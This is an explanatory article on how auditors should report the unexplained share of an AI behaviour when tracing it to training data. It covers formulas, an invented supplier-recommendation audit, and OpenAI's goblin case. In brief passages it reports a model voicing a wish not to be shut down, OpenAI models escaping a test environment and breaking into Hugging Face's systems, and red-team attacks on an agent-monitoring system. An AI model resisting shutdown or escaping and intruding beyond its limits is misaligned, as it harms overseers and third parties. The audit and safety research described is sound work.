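# Reporting unattributed training influence in AI model audits

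## What tracing a behaviour to its training data leaves unexplained

A machine-learning model gets most of its behaviour from its training data. In an audit of a behaviour's origin, someone outside the team that built the model tries to find out which data produced a particular behaviour, such as a tendency to recommend one company's products. The auditor first chooses a behaviour measure, often the percentage of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and then works out how much of it particular documents or datasets account for. Some of it almost always remains unexplained, and the auditor has to decide how to report this unattributed share.

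An audit's client is usually the developer, because only the developer can open the training data to inspection. The audit report has a wider readership. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify a developer's promises but cannot do so from public information alone. Access to the data can determine what an audit finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

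### Taking the data away

Training data attribution methods estimate how removing given training data or adding more would change a model's behaviour. The auditor wants to know what the model would do if it had been trained without that data.

The most direct way to test whether the suspect data caused the behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model by the same procedure, and measure the behaviour again. But two models trained on identical data still differ, since training involves random choices such as the order of the data and the starting weights. Because of this training noise, a single retrained model proves little, and a careful auditor averages over several. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), which proposes a model design with attribution built in, describes the usual question in this form but cautions that the answer is not the only ground truth for explaining one particular trained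 model. An average over runs describes the training recipe, while the client usually wants to know about one deployed model. If that model picked up its habit partly through an unlucky ordering of the data, no document accounts for that part.

Retraining over and over is feasible only for small models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls it prohibitively expensive for large ones, and the company's researchers instead applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, and they need only the model that already exists. In the form that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give, and leaving sign conventions aside, the score of training example *i* is

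$$\tau_i = \nabla_\theta f^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L_i$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *f* for the output under study and *L<sub>i</sub>* for the model's error on example *i*. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term gives the direction in which example *i* pushes the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse converts the push into the distance the parameters would move before the rest of the data held them back. The first term converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

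Influence functions give accurate estimates for linear models. They assume that the error surface is locally a simple bowl, which can be badly wrong for deep networks. Park and colleagues found influence functions much worse than their own method, TRAK, at predicting the results of retraining deep networks. Most attribution methods also assume that the influence of a group of examples equals the sum of the individual influences. Two datasets that carry the same message can break this assumption, because either one is enough to sustain the behaviour, which disappears only when the auditor removes both.

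Anthropic also found that a small fraction of the data carried most of the influence on a given response, but no single passage contributed much. When the researchers traced a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down, the most influential passages for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. An auditor who searches a large model's data for text that resembles the behaviour may therefore miss the most influential passages. Whatever method the auditor uses, many tiny influences will probably remain unattributed.

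Auditors can test whether an attribution method is trustworthy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the output of interest. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over the test examples. An LDS of 1 means the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order, 0 means its ranking is no better than chance, and 0.5 means it orders very roughly two in three pairs of models correctly. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the LDS. Training noise lowers the score even for a perfect method, so a raw LDS needs correcting before it is used to estimate an unexplained share.

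### What is not on the list

An attribution method assigns one score to each example in the dataset it receives. The scores therefore cover only listed data, meaning the training data that the auditor holds or knows about. A document outside that dataset gets no score, which is different from a score of zero. An unlisted source is anything that shaped the model through training but is missing from the listed data, whether by oversight or concealment.

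A high LDS does not rule out influence from unlisted sources. Suppose one such source affected the starting checkpoint, the already trained weights from which every retrained model begins, and raises the behaviour measure by ten percentage points in every retrained model. Adding ten points to every result doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation stays the same. A method could therefore score a perfect 1 without detecting the ten-point increase.

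Unattributed influence often enters through starting checkpoints, because a developer who builds on someone else's weights inherits the effects of data the developer may have no record of. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on where language models' data come from, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note that data enter at several stages (pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment) and that earlier versions of a dataset can become inaccessible. They also describe how a model trained on another model's text can inherit that model's biases, and how this adds a second layer of uncertainty about unknown sources. An auditor may have every generated document and still not know what shaped the model that generated them.

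Reward signals have even less connection to particular documents. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a technical error made rewards in 8% of training episodes depend partly on the model's scratchpad, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This put training pressure on the reasoning itself. An auditor who deleted documents one at a time and retrained the model would not have found the error, because it was in the scoring.

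An unattributed share can contain approximation error, training noise, non-additive effects, and real influence from unlisted sources. Auditors cannot tell from its size how much each contributes. An unattributed share of one fifth might come entirely from an influence function's approximation error, or mostly from undisclosed fine-tuning data.

### Third-party auditing in late 2026

Outside audits of the most capable models are new, and hardly any have examined where a behaviour came from. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, or grades of confidence in an audit's conclusions, and placed the best practice at the time in the lowest. Auditors have since gained more access. In March one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Charnock and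 colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. A second followed in the summer, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

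By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms are narrower than promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks on site are not comparable to employee-like access, and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI keeps internal. Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's safety statute, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators.

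Apollo Research's part of the OpenAI programme is probably the nearest thing to an origin audit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four months of work by six people, and one of its four areas is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will see training data, among other materials. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident METR called for something closer to an origin audit, with independent investigators establishing whether misbehaviour traces back to specific reinforcement learning runs, and that METR acknowledged a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

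As of December 2026, there appears to be no standard for reporting an unattributed share, including what the figure should be a share of and how large it may be before a report has to mention it. Broader audit standards are limited too. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers independence, access and transparency, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it does not require access to the development process. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at AI systems as a whole, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor. In a statement included in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said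 that no standards exist for embedded evaluations.

Some assessors disclose the limits of their access. Transluce intends to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions it worked under. An assessor could make such disclosures in full without stating how much of a behaviour the attribution failed to account for.

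The choice of attribution method is equally unregulated, and it can change the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete view of the data's influence. It adds that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim, even if other methods give negative results.

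### An invented audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. A client's model recommends one supplier on 30% of 1,000 purchasing questions worded to favour no supplier. The listed data contain two suspect sets, reviews (set A) and forum posts (set B). The model is small enough to retrain, so the auditor can remove A, B or both and measure how the 30% changes. An auditor of a frontier model would have to rely far more on estimates.

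The client wants to publish the sentence "no hidden data source drove this behaviour", which is an exclusion claim, a statement that some source did not cause the behaviour. Retraining the model without A and B would give evidence about those two sources, but the client's sentence is about data that the auditor has not seen and that may not exist. A hidden source may have had a substantial effect even if A and B explain nearly all of the behaviour, although the client will presumably argue that this leaves little for a hidden source to have done.

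The auditor first has to decide whether to measure the unattributed share against the full 30% or only against the excess over an ordinary rate of recommendation, then calculate a confidence interval for it. Next, the auditor plants data with a known effect, counts how often the search misses it, and checks whether the list of training data is complete. The auditor needs these results to judge whether a small unattributed share can rule out a hidden source. The auditor then compares the share, or its upper bound, with the threshold for disclosure before wording the finding.

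## Deciding what the unattributed share is a share of

In the invented case, the auditor estimates how much of the recommendation habit comes from sets A and B by retraining the model several times on each of four versions of the listed data and averaging the results for each version. With all the listed data, the retrained models recommend the supplier on 28% of the 1,000 questions, compared with 30% for the deployed model. The rate is 18% without the reviews in set A, 26% without the forum posts in set B, and 6% without either set.

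An auditor can calculate from these four numbers that either 57% or 21% of the behaviour is unattributed, and a routine check of the attribution method gives 75%. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but they are shares of different things, so anyone who reads only the percentage has to guess what it is a share of.

### The drop after removal

For most clients the natural total is the behaviour itself. The unattributed share is then

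$$U_{\text{drop}} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{without}}}{m_{\text{all}}}$$

where *m*<sub>all</sub> is the behaviour measure after retraining on all the listed data, and *m*<sub>without</sub> is the measure after retraining without the data that the auditor holds responsible. Removing A and B together lowers the rate by 22 points, from 28% to 6%, which leaves 6/28, or 21%, unattributed. An auditor who removes one set at a time finds a drop of 10 points for A and 2 points for B. Adding those drops gives 12 points and leaves 16/28, or 57%, unattributed.

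This kind of share suits a claim about what the model would do without the data, provided the auditor has the resources to retrain it. However, a model may behave differently simply because it has less training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which looks at the sentences that teach language models grammar, accounts for this by also retraining models without a random group of sentences matched to the influential ones. It then reports the extra drop in accuracy beyond that caused by the random removal. The auditor could do the same. If removing an equal number of random documents took the rate from 28% to 27%, only 21 of the 22 points would be specific to A and B.

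### Redundant sources

The figures of 57% and 21% differ because A and B are redundant, meaning each can sustain much of the behaviour without the other. Of the 28 points, removing A alone eliminates 10 and removing B alone eliminates 2. Another 10 disappear only when both are removed, and 6 remain in every case. An auditor who adds the separate drops counts 12 points as explained and leaves the 10 shared points in the unattributed share, even though their sources are known.

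The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the auditor starts from the models trained without either set, which recommend the supplier on 6% of questions, and adds each set separately. Adding A raises the rate by 20 points and adding B raises it by 12. The sum is 32 points, which is more than the whole behaviour, so the unattributed share is minus 14%.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. For near-duplicate examples, the sum of individual influences overstates the effect of adding the group and understates the effect of removing it. They point out that standard influence functions are additive because of the approximation they use, and that the effects of actual retraining need not add up. Their estimator adds a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the model in similar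 directions. It tracked the results of retraining substantially better than the plain sum on all six dataset and model combinations they tried, though the models were small classifiers.

In linear regression the size of the error has an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, considered a dataset with *c* identical copies of one example and compared the effect of removing all of them with the effect of removing one:

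$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

Here *h* is the leverage of a single copy, a measure of how strongly the fitted model depends on it. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6, whereas an additive method would predict 2. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first, so adding the separate effects overstates their combined effect.

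Leaving even one similar record in the data can hide most of the effect of deleting a record. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments on synthetic data made up of families of similar records. Deleting a record with no similar records caused a median loss equal to about 33% of the model's original test error. When one similar record stayed in the data, the loss was about 4%.

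Redundancy can also lead an auditor to discard a source too early. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) describes masked influence, where an observation looks unimportant until others are removed. For example, removing set B reduces the behaviour by 2 points while A is present and by 12 points once A is gone. An auditor who ignored every source whose removal caused a drop of less than 5 points would discard B, remove only A, and report that 18/28, or 64%, of the behaviour was unattributed.

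With two suspect sets, the auditor can retrain on every combination. Ten sets would have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for most audits, but removing all ten at once takes one more round of retraining and gives the joint drop. If the client also wants to know how much of the drop belongs to each set, a common answer is the Shapley value, which averages a set's effect over every order in which the auditor could remove the sets. A's effect is 10 points if it is removed first and 20 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 15. B's is 7. The two add up to the joint drop of 22 points, so the unattributed share stays at 21%.

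### The last six points

Models retrained without A and B still recommend the supplier on 6% of the questions. This rate may be ordinary, because a model that answers purchasing questions has to name a supplier. If each question had about sixteen equally suitable suppliers, an impartial model would name any one of them about 6% of the time.

An auditor who wants to explain only the excess over an ordinary rate *b* subtracts it from both parts of the fraction:

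$$U_{\text{excess}} = \frac{m_{\text{without}} - b}{m_{\text{all}} - b}$$

If *b* is zero, the result is still 21%. A base rate of 3% lowers the unattributed share to 12%, and one of 6% lowers it to zero, although the auditor has traced no further influence in either case.

The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for the base rate. If the auditor sets *b* to 6% because that rate remained after the removal, the unattributed share is zero by definition, whatever caused those six points. Other developers' models might provide a better estimate, but they may have learned from the same web pages as the client's model. If those pages include an unlisted source, the base rate will include the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor could instead use the supplier's market share, which doesn't depend on anyone's training data, but an impartial adviser wouldn't necessarily recommend suppliers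 in proportion to their sales.

Without an independent estimate, the auditor should report the unattributed share as 21% of the full 28% and add that some or all of those six points may be ordinary recommendations.

### Variation between retrained models

The 75% comes from a different experiment. The auditor draws random halves of the listed documents, retrains a model on each half, and compares the recommendation rates with those that the attribution method predicted. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, the unattributed share of the variation is

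$$U_{\text{var}} = 1 - r^2$$

The unattributed share of the variation is one minus the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% unattributed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses ranks, so its square gives a share of the variation in ranks. An auditor also has to correct either figure for training noise.

The total here is the variance between retrained models, which may be largely unrelated to the 28%. A random half of the documents usually contains about half of A and half of B. Because the sets are redundant, that may be enough to keep the recommendation rate high in nearly every model. The rates might then differ by only a point or two, and the 75% would refer to those small differences. Like the LDS, the correlation misses any source that raises the rate equally in every model. It also misses errors of scale, because predicted changes half as large as the real ones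 can still correlate perfectly with them.

The result also depends on which data the auditor leaves out. For the four original retraining results, 28%, 18%, 26% and 6%, the best additive formula starts at 8.5 points and adds 15 for A and 7 for B. It misses each result by 2.5 points and leaves only 8% of the variance unexplained. Removing whole sets changes the rate a lot, and an additive formula can capture most of that change. For the same behaviour and the same two sources, the unexplained share can therefore be 8% or 75%, depending on the experiment.

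Shares of variation are useful for comparing attribution methods, or for deciding whether to trust one on a model that is too large to retrain. Even then, part of the unexplained variation may come from the method's assumption that effects add up. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, compared ways of predicting a model's behaviour from the groups of data in its training set. A linear datamodel has the form

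$$\hat{v} = \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j z_j$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if group *j* is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, θ<sub>*j*</sub> is that group's fixed contribution, and θ<sub>0</sub> is a baseline. The researchers' alternative also allows a group's contribution to depend on which other groups are present. They tested both on models fine-tuned to learn factual associations. The proportion of variance explained on subsets that neither datamodel had seen rose from 0.579 with the linear version to 0.668 with theirs. The unexplained share fell from 42% to 33%, although nobody had found a new source.

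The improvement was much larger on a reasoning task with 24 groups of data. Using about 0.006% of the possible subsets, one version of the new datamodel had a normalised prediction error 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions, so the factual test is probably a better guide to ordinary data.

Geneticists face a similar problem. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes, and for most traits the known gene variants accounted for much less of it than family studies suggested. In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) showed that some of the gap could be "phantom heritability", which appears when researchers assume that genetic effects add up. In one example, a trait depends on the weakest of four biological pathways. Twin comparisons give an apparent heritability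 of 54.0%, but the additive effects of all the variants come to only 25.4%, so a geneticist who had found every variant would still believe that 53% of the heritability was missing. For Crohn's disease, they calculated that interactions could account for 80% of the missing part if the disease involved three such pathways. Later evidence is mixed. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, a study of yeast, found that additive effects explained 43.7% of the variation and interactions between pairs of genes 9.2%. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* found evidence of interactions in all 25 human traits it examined in the UK Biobank, while *Considerations in the search for epistasis* notes that studies may lack the statistical power to find every variant. The ten shared points in the invented audit are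 phantom in Zuk and colleagues' sense, since no search for further sources will explain them. But an auditor can't assume that interactions explain a gap without measuring the joint drop.

### Removing one source from a very large dataset

Redundancy probably matters more as datasets grow. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Nature Communications, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. They found that removing any one source had less effect as the training set grew, and called this attribution decay.

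Measuring the effect of removing each source directly would have meant retraining a model for every source. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how the researchers avoided this by building each generator from many smaller components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component trained on it. They then generated the picture again from the same starting noise and text prompt, so any change came from the removal. For each generated picture, they measured its distance from the most different alternative that removing one source could produce. That distance is an upper limit on how much removing any single source could change the picture.

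Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on seven public collections. The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images, according to the Spanish-language trade publication Diario TI, and the source they removed could be one image, every photograph of one person, or every work by one artist. The largest possible change followed an inverse power law, so multiplying the dataset's size by a given factor always divided the change by the same amount. The decay also appeared when they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale instead of switching off components. It persisted when they held the removed fraction constant, so it didn't occur merely because each source became a smaller part of the data.

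Dai argues that if no single removal changes an image, it makes little sense to attribute the image to any one piece of data. That is reasonable, but the image may still have a traceable origin. Suppose the auditor in the invented case split A and B into a thousand small batches. Removing any one batch would probably change almost nothing, and the separate drops might leave nearly 100% of the behaviour unattributed. Removing all the batches together would still lower the rate from 28% to 6%.

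Dai and Gifford attribute the decay to redundancy, because the remaining images preserve enough of the same patterns. For example, Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if its data included parodies or glimpses of the painting. Diario TI reports that Dai and Gifford's paper treats attribution to one source separately from the influence of groups or of the whole dataset, and doesn't rule out that a model memorises particular examples.

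Researchers do not yet know whether large language models show the same decay. If they do, an auditor who removes one document at a time will find almost everything unattributed, but that result will not be evidence of a hidden source. The report should therefore state the unit of removal, such as a document, an author or a whole dataset.

### Attribution scores and similar text

When retraining is too expensive, an auditor may have only the attribution scores themselves. The unattributed share is then often the part of the total score that falls outside the documents the auditor names:

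$$U_{\text{score}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in S} |\tau_i|}{\sum_{i \in L} |\tau_i|}$$

Here τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of document *i*, *S* is the set of named documents, and *L* is all the listed data. The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative influences would otherwise cancel. If three documents had scores of 6, 4 and −5, the signed total would be 5, and the highest-scoring document would account for 120% of it. With absolute values, the total is 15 and that document accounts for 40%.

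This share helps an auditor decide how many documents to read. Anthropic reported a share of this kind when it found that a small fraction of the data carried most of the influence on a response. The share is a poor basis for claims about unlisted sources because they have no scores. An auditor who named every listed document would reach an unattributed share of zero even if an unlisted source had caused most of the behaviour.

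Another approach starts from the outputs and counts those that resemble nothing in the training data:

$$U_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{outputs whose best match scores below a cutoff}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure the resemblance and applied it to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pre-training data. For each output, they retrieved the 100 training passages closest in meaning, scored these again with a more precise model, and divided the best match's score by the score that comparable human-written text received. They treat an output as novel if this ratio is below 1, which means the output is less similar to the training data than the human text is. They report median ratios, so an auditor who wants a share of outputs has to choose a cutoff, and the share will depend on it.

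Similarity is relevant to questions about copying, but it can't establish what caused an output. When Davydov and colleagues asked one SmolLM2 model what happens if you swallow gum, its answer that this was not harmful scored 4.88. A version further trained to follow instructions warned of a possible blockage and scored 0.51. The low score shows that the pre-training data contain no close match, but not which data taught the model to answer that way. The further training is an obvious candidate. In a later version of the paper, Davydov and colleagues caution against using the scores to make claims about where data came from.

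A close match can be just as misleading. Dai and Gifford also tested methods that attribute a generated picture to the most similar training image, and Diario TI reports that the estimated proportion of false attributions rose as the dataset grew. In the invented audit, almost every recommendation would probably resemble some review in set A, so the share of outputs without similar training text might be close to zero, even though the model still makes some of those recommendations after the auditor removes A and B.

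### OpenAI's goblins

Investigators at a company often begin with another kind of share, the proportion of a behaviour that occurs in a particular place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed public example. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

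The numbers didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The company next looked at reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described how the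 habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours playful answers, some of those contain goblins, and developers then use the model's answers as fine-tuning data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with the two words. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make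 it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction.

The 66.7% is the share of goblin mentions that appeared in Nerdy responses. It doesn't measure how many mentions the Nerdy reward caused, so the remaining third is not the unattributed share. Some Nerdy responses might have mentioned goblins without the reward, since the prompt itself asked for playful language. The reward may also have caused many of the mentions in other responses, because the habit transferred.

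The two shares can be far apart. Suppose the reward doubled the number of mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt. It would have caused half the mentions in each group, and so half of all mentions, however they were divided between the groups. If it had increased them tenfold, it would have caused 90%. The 66.7% would be compatible with either increase.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, whether by a little or a lot, so it does not measure how much the reward contributed to the habit. Together with the transfer to other responses, it is convincing evidence that the reward did contribute. But OpenAI calls the reward one of many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour, and does not estimate how much of the increase came from this reward, from the reuse of model outputs, or from anything else. It also reports no retraining without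 the reward, which would have tested its contribution directly.

Even that test could have misled OpenAI if it had changed only one thing. The reward and the goblin-filled fine-tuning data may be redundant in the same way as sets A and B, with either one enough to keep the habit going. OpenAI would have needed to retrain three times, once without the reward, once without the data, and once without both. Removing both from later training was a sensible fix, but the result can't show how much each contributed.

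### Choosing and naming the total

An auditor should write down the claim first and choose the denominator to match it. Readers of the invented audit want to know how much of the recommendation habit would remain without the sources the auditor found. The denominator should therefore be the 28% rate after retraining on all the listed data, and the auditor should remove every suspect set at once. This gives an unattributed share of 21%. The 75% figure belongs in a description of how well the attribution method works. The 57% figure shouldn't be the headline because 10 of its 16 percentage points have a known source.

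The auditor should include the total, the unit of removal and any base rate in the figure's name, and give the number of percentage points beside the percentage. In the invented audit, the auditor could write: "After we removed the reviews and forum posts together, retrained models still recommended the supplier on 6% of questions. This is 21% of the 28% rate with all listed data included. We subtracted no base rate." If the model is too large to retrain and the auditor has only added up attribution scores, the auditor should call the result an estimate and state that it assumes the effects are additive.

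The auditor should also choose the denominator before seeing the results. In this audit, someone who chose it afterwards could report an unattributed share anywhere from 0% to 75% without falsifying any data.

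## Putting a confidence interval on the unattributed share

The auditor in the invented case estimated the unattributed share as 21% of the recommendation rate and 75% of the variation between retrained models. Both estimates come from a limited number of training runs, so another auditor who repeated the work with different random seeds would get somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If many auditors repeated the work and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as long as the calculation's assumptions held.

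Those assumptions matter because part of the unattributed share isn't random. Extra training runs average out random variation, but they don't correct a consistently biased attribution formula or reveal an unlisted dataset.

### What the share is made of

An unattributed share can have five parts, and the auditor needs a different test for each.

| Part | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Training noise | Retrain several times on identical data with different seeds |
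| Randomness in the attribution method | Repeat the attribution with new seeds and compare the scores |
| Systematic method error | Compare predicted with actual changes while holding the training seeds fixed |
| Interactions between data | Remove groups of data separately, then together |
| Missing sources | None that uses only listed data; planted sources and checks of the data list give indirect evidence |

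Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate training noise from the rest with a short formula. If *f* is the output of a model trained on some selection of the data, and *f̂* is the output that an attribution method predicts, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where the averages are over training runs on the same selection. The squared term on the right is the gap between the prediction and the average result, which a better method could close. The variance is training noise. No method can predict it from the data, because the data are the same in every run.

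An auditor can eliminate the variance by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that training on the same data always gives the same model. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. It also suits clients who want to know about the model they deployed, provided the developer kept the original seeds. With the seeds fixed, predictions from Ilyas and Engstrom's method correlated at 0.96 with the actual results for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. These tests removed a random 1% of the data, so they are weaker evidence about removing whole datasets such as A and B.

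Attribution scores vary randomly because they depend on which trained model the auditor analyses, and because many methods compress the calculation at random to save memory. *dattri* (2024), which introduces a software library for attribution, reports this variation separately from the variation due to the choice of test subsets. With five repetitions of each, both were small, except for methods whose linear datamodeling score (LDS) was close to zero.

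Influence scores can be repeatable and still be wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image classifiers from different starting weights and compared each example's influence across them. When they measured influence by retraining without the example, the correlation between scores from different starting weights was only 0.04 on handwritten digits. Some methods that need less compute had correlations above 0.85, but the most stable methods were the worst at finding deliberately poisoned examples.

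Checking pairs of data groups is not enough to account for interactions. On the factual fine-tuning task described earlier, where the additive formula explained 0.579 of the variance, Heidari and colleagues also tried a formula with a term for every pair of groups, which explained slightly less, 0.565. Averaging several versions of their own datamodel explained 0.734, leaving 27% unexplained. But the results varied across the 15 random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11, so small differences between these methods mean little.

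### How training noise inflates the share

Training noise widens the interval and also makes the unattributed share too large on average. An auditor can calculate the size of this average error.

Suppose the auditor trains *R* models on each random subset of the data and averages their outputs. Let σ<sub>F</sub>² be the variance between subsets that would remain if there were no training noise, and σ<sub>ε</sub>² the noise variance of a single run. Averaging reduces the noise variance to σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*R*, so the averaged outputs have a total variance of σ<sub>F</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*R*. The noise has no relation to the method's predictions *g*, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. The observed correlation is therefore

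$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,F)}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation without training noise and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and the correction for it goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply it to the LDS.

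For a perfect method, ρ is 1 and the formula gives an apparent unattributed share of λ/(*R* + λ). Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models by retraining each one thousands of times. The table shows the share that a perfect method would seem to leave unexplained at their median values.

| Task and model | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10, ResNet-9) | 3.43 | 77% | 41% | 15% |
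| Matching questions to answers (QNLI, BERT) | 0.19 | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2, GPT-2) | 0.39 | 28% | 7% | 2% |

An auditor who trained one image classifier per subset could therefore report 77% as unattributed even if the attribution had missed nothing. The image classifiers started from random weights, while the BERT and GPT-2 models started from fixed pre-trained weights, which is probably one reason for the difference. An auditor still can't reuse λ from a similar model, because λ also depends on the behaviour. Redundant sources such as A and B weaken the signal, which increases λ.

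The correction needs at least two runs for each subset. The auditor calculates the variance between runs on the same subset and averages it over all subsets, which gives σ<sub>ε</sub>². The auditor then subtracts σ<sub>ε</sub>²/*R* from the variance of the subset averages to estimate σ<sub>F</sub>². Dividing the covariance between predictions and outputs by σ<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>F</sub> gives the corrected correlation.

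Sometimes the estimated noise exceeds the observed variance, so subtracting it gives a negative number. The published algorithm then returns a correlation of zero. That may be a sensible default for comparing methods, but in an audit it would mean reporting an unattributed share of 100%. The auditor should instead report that the experiment was too noisy to give a figure.

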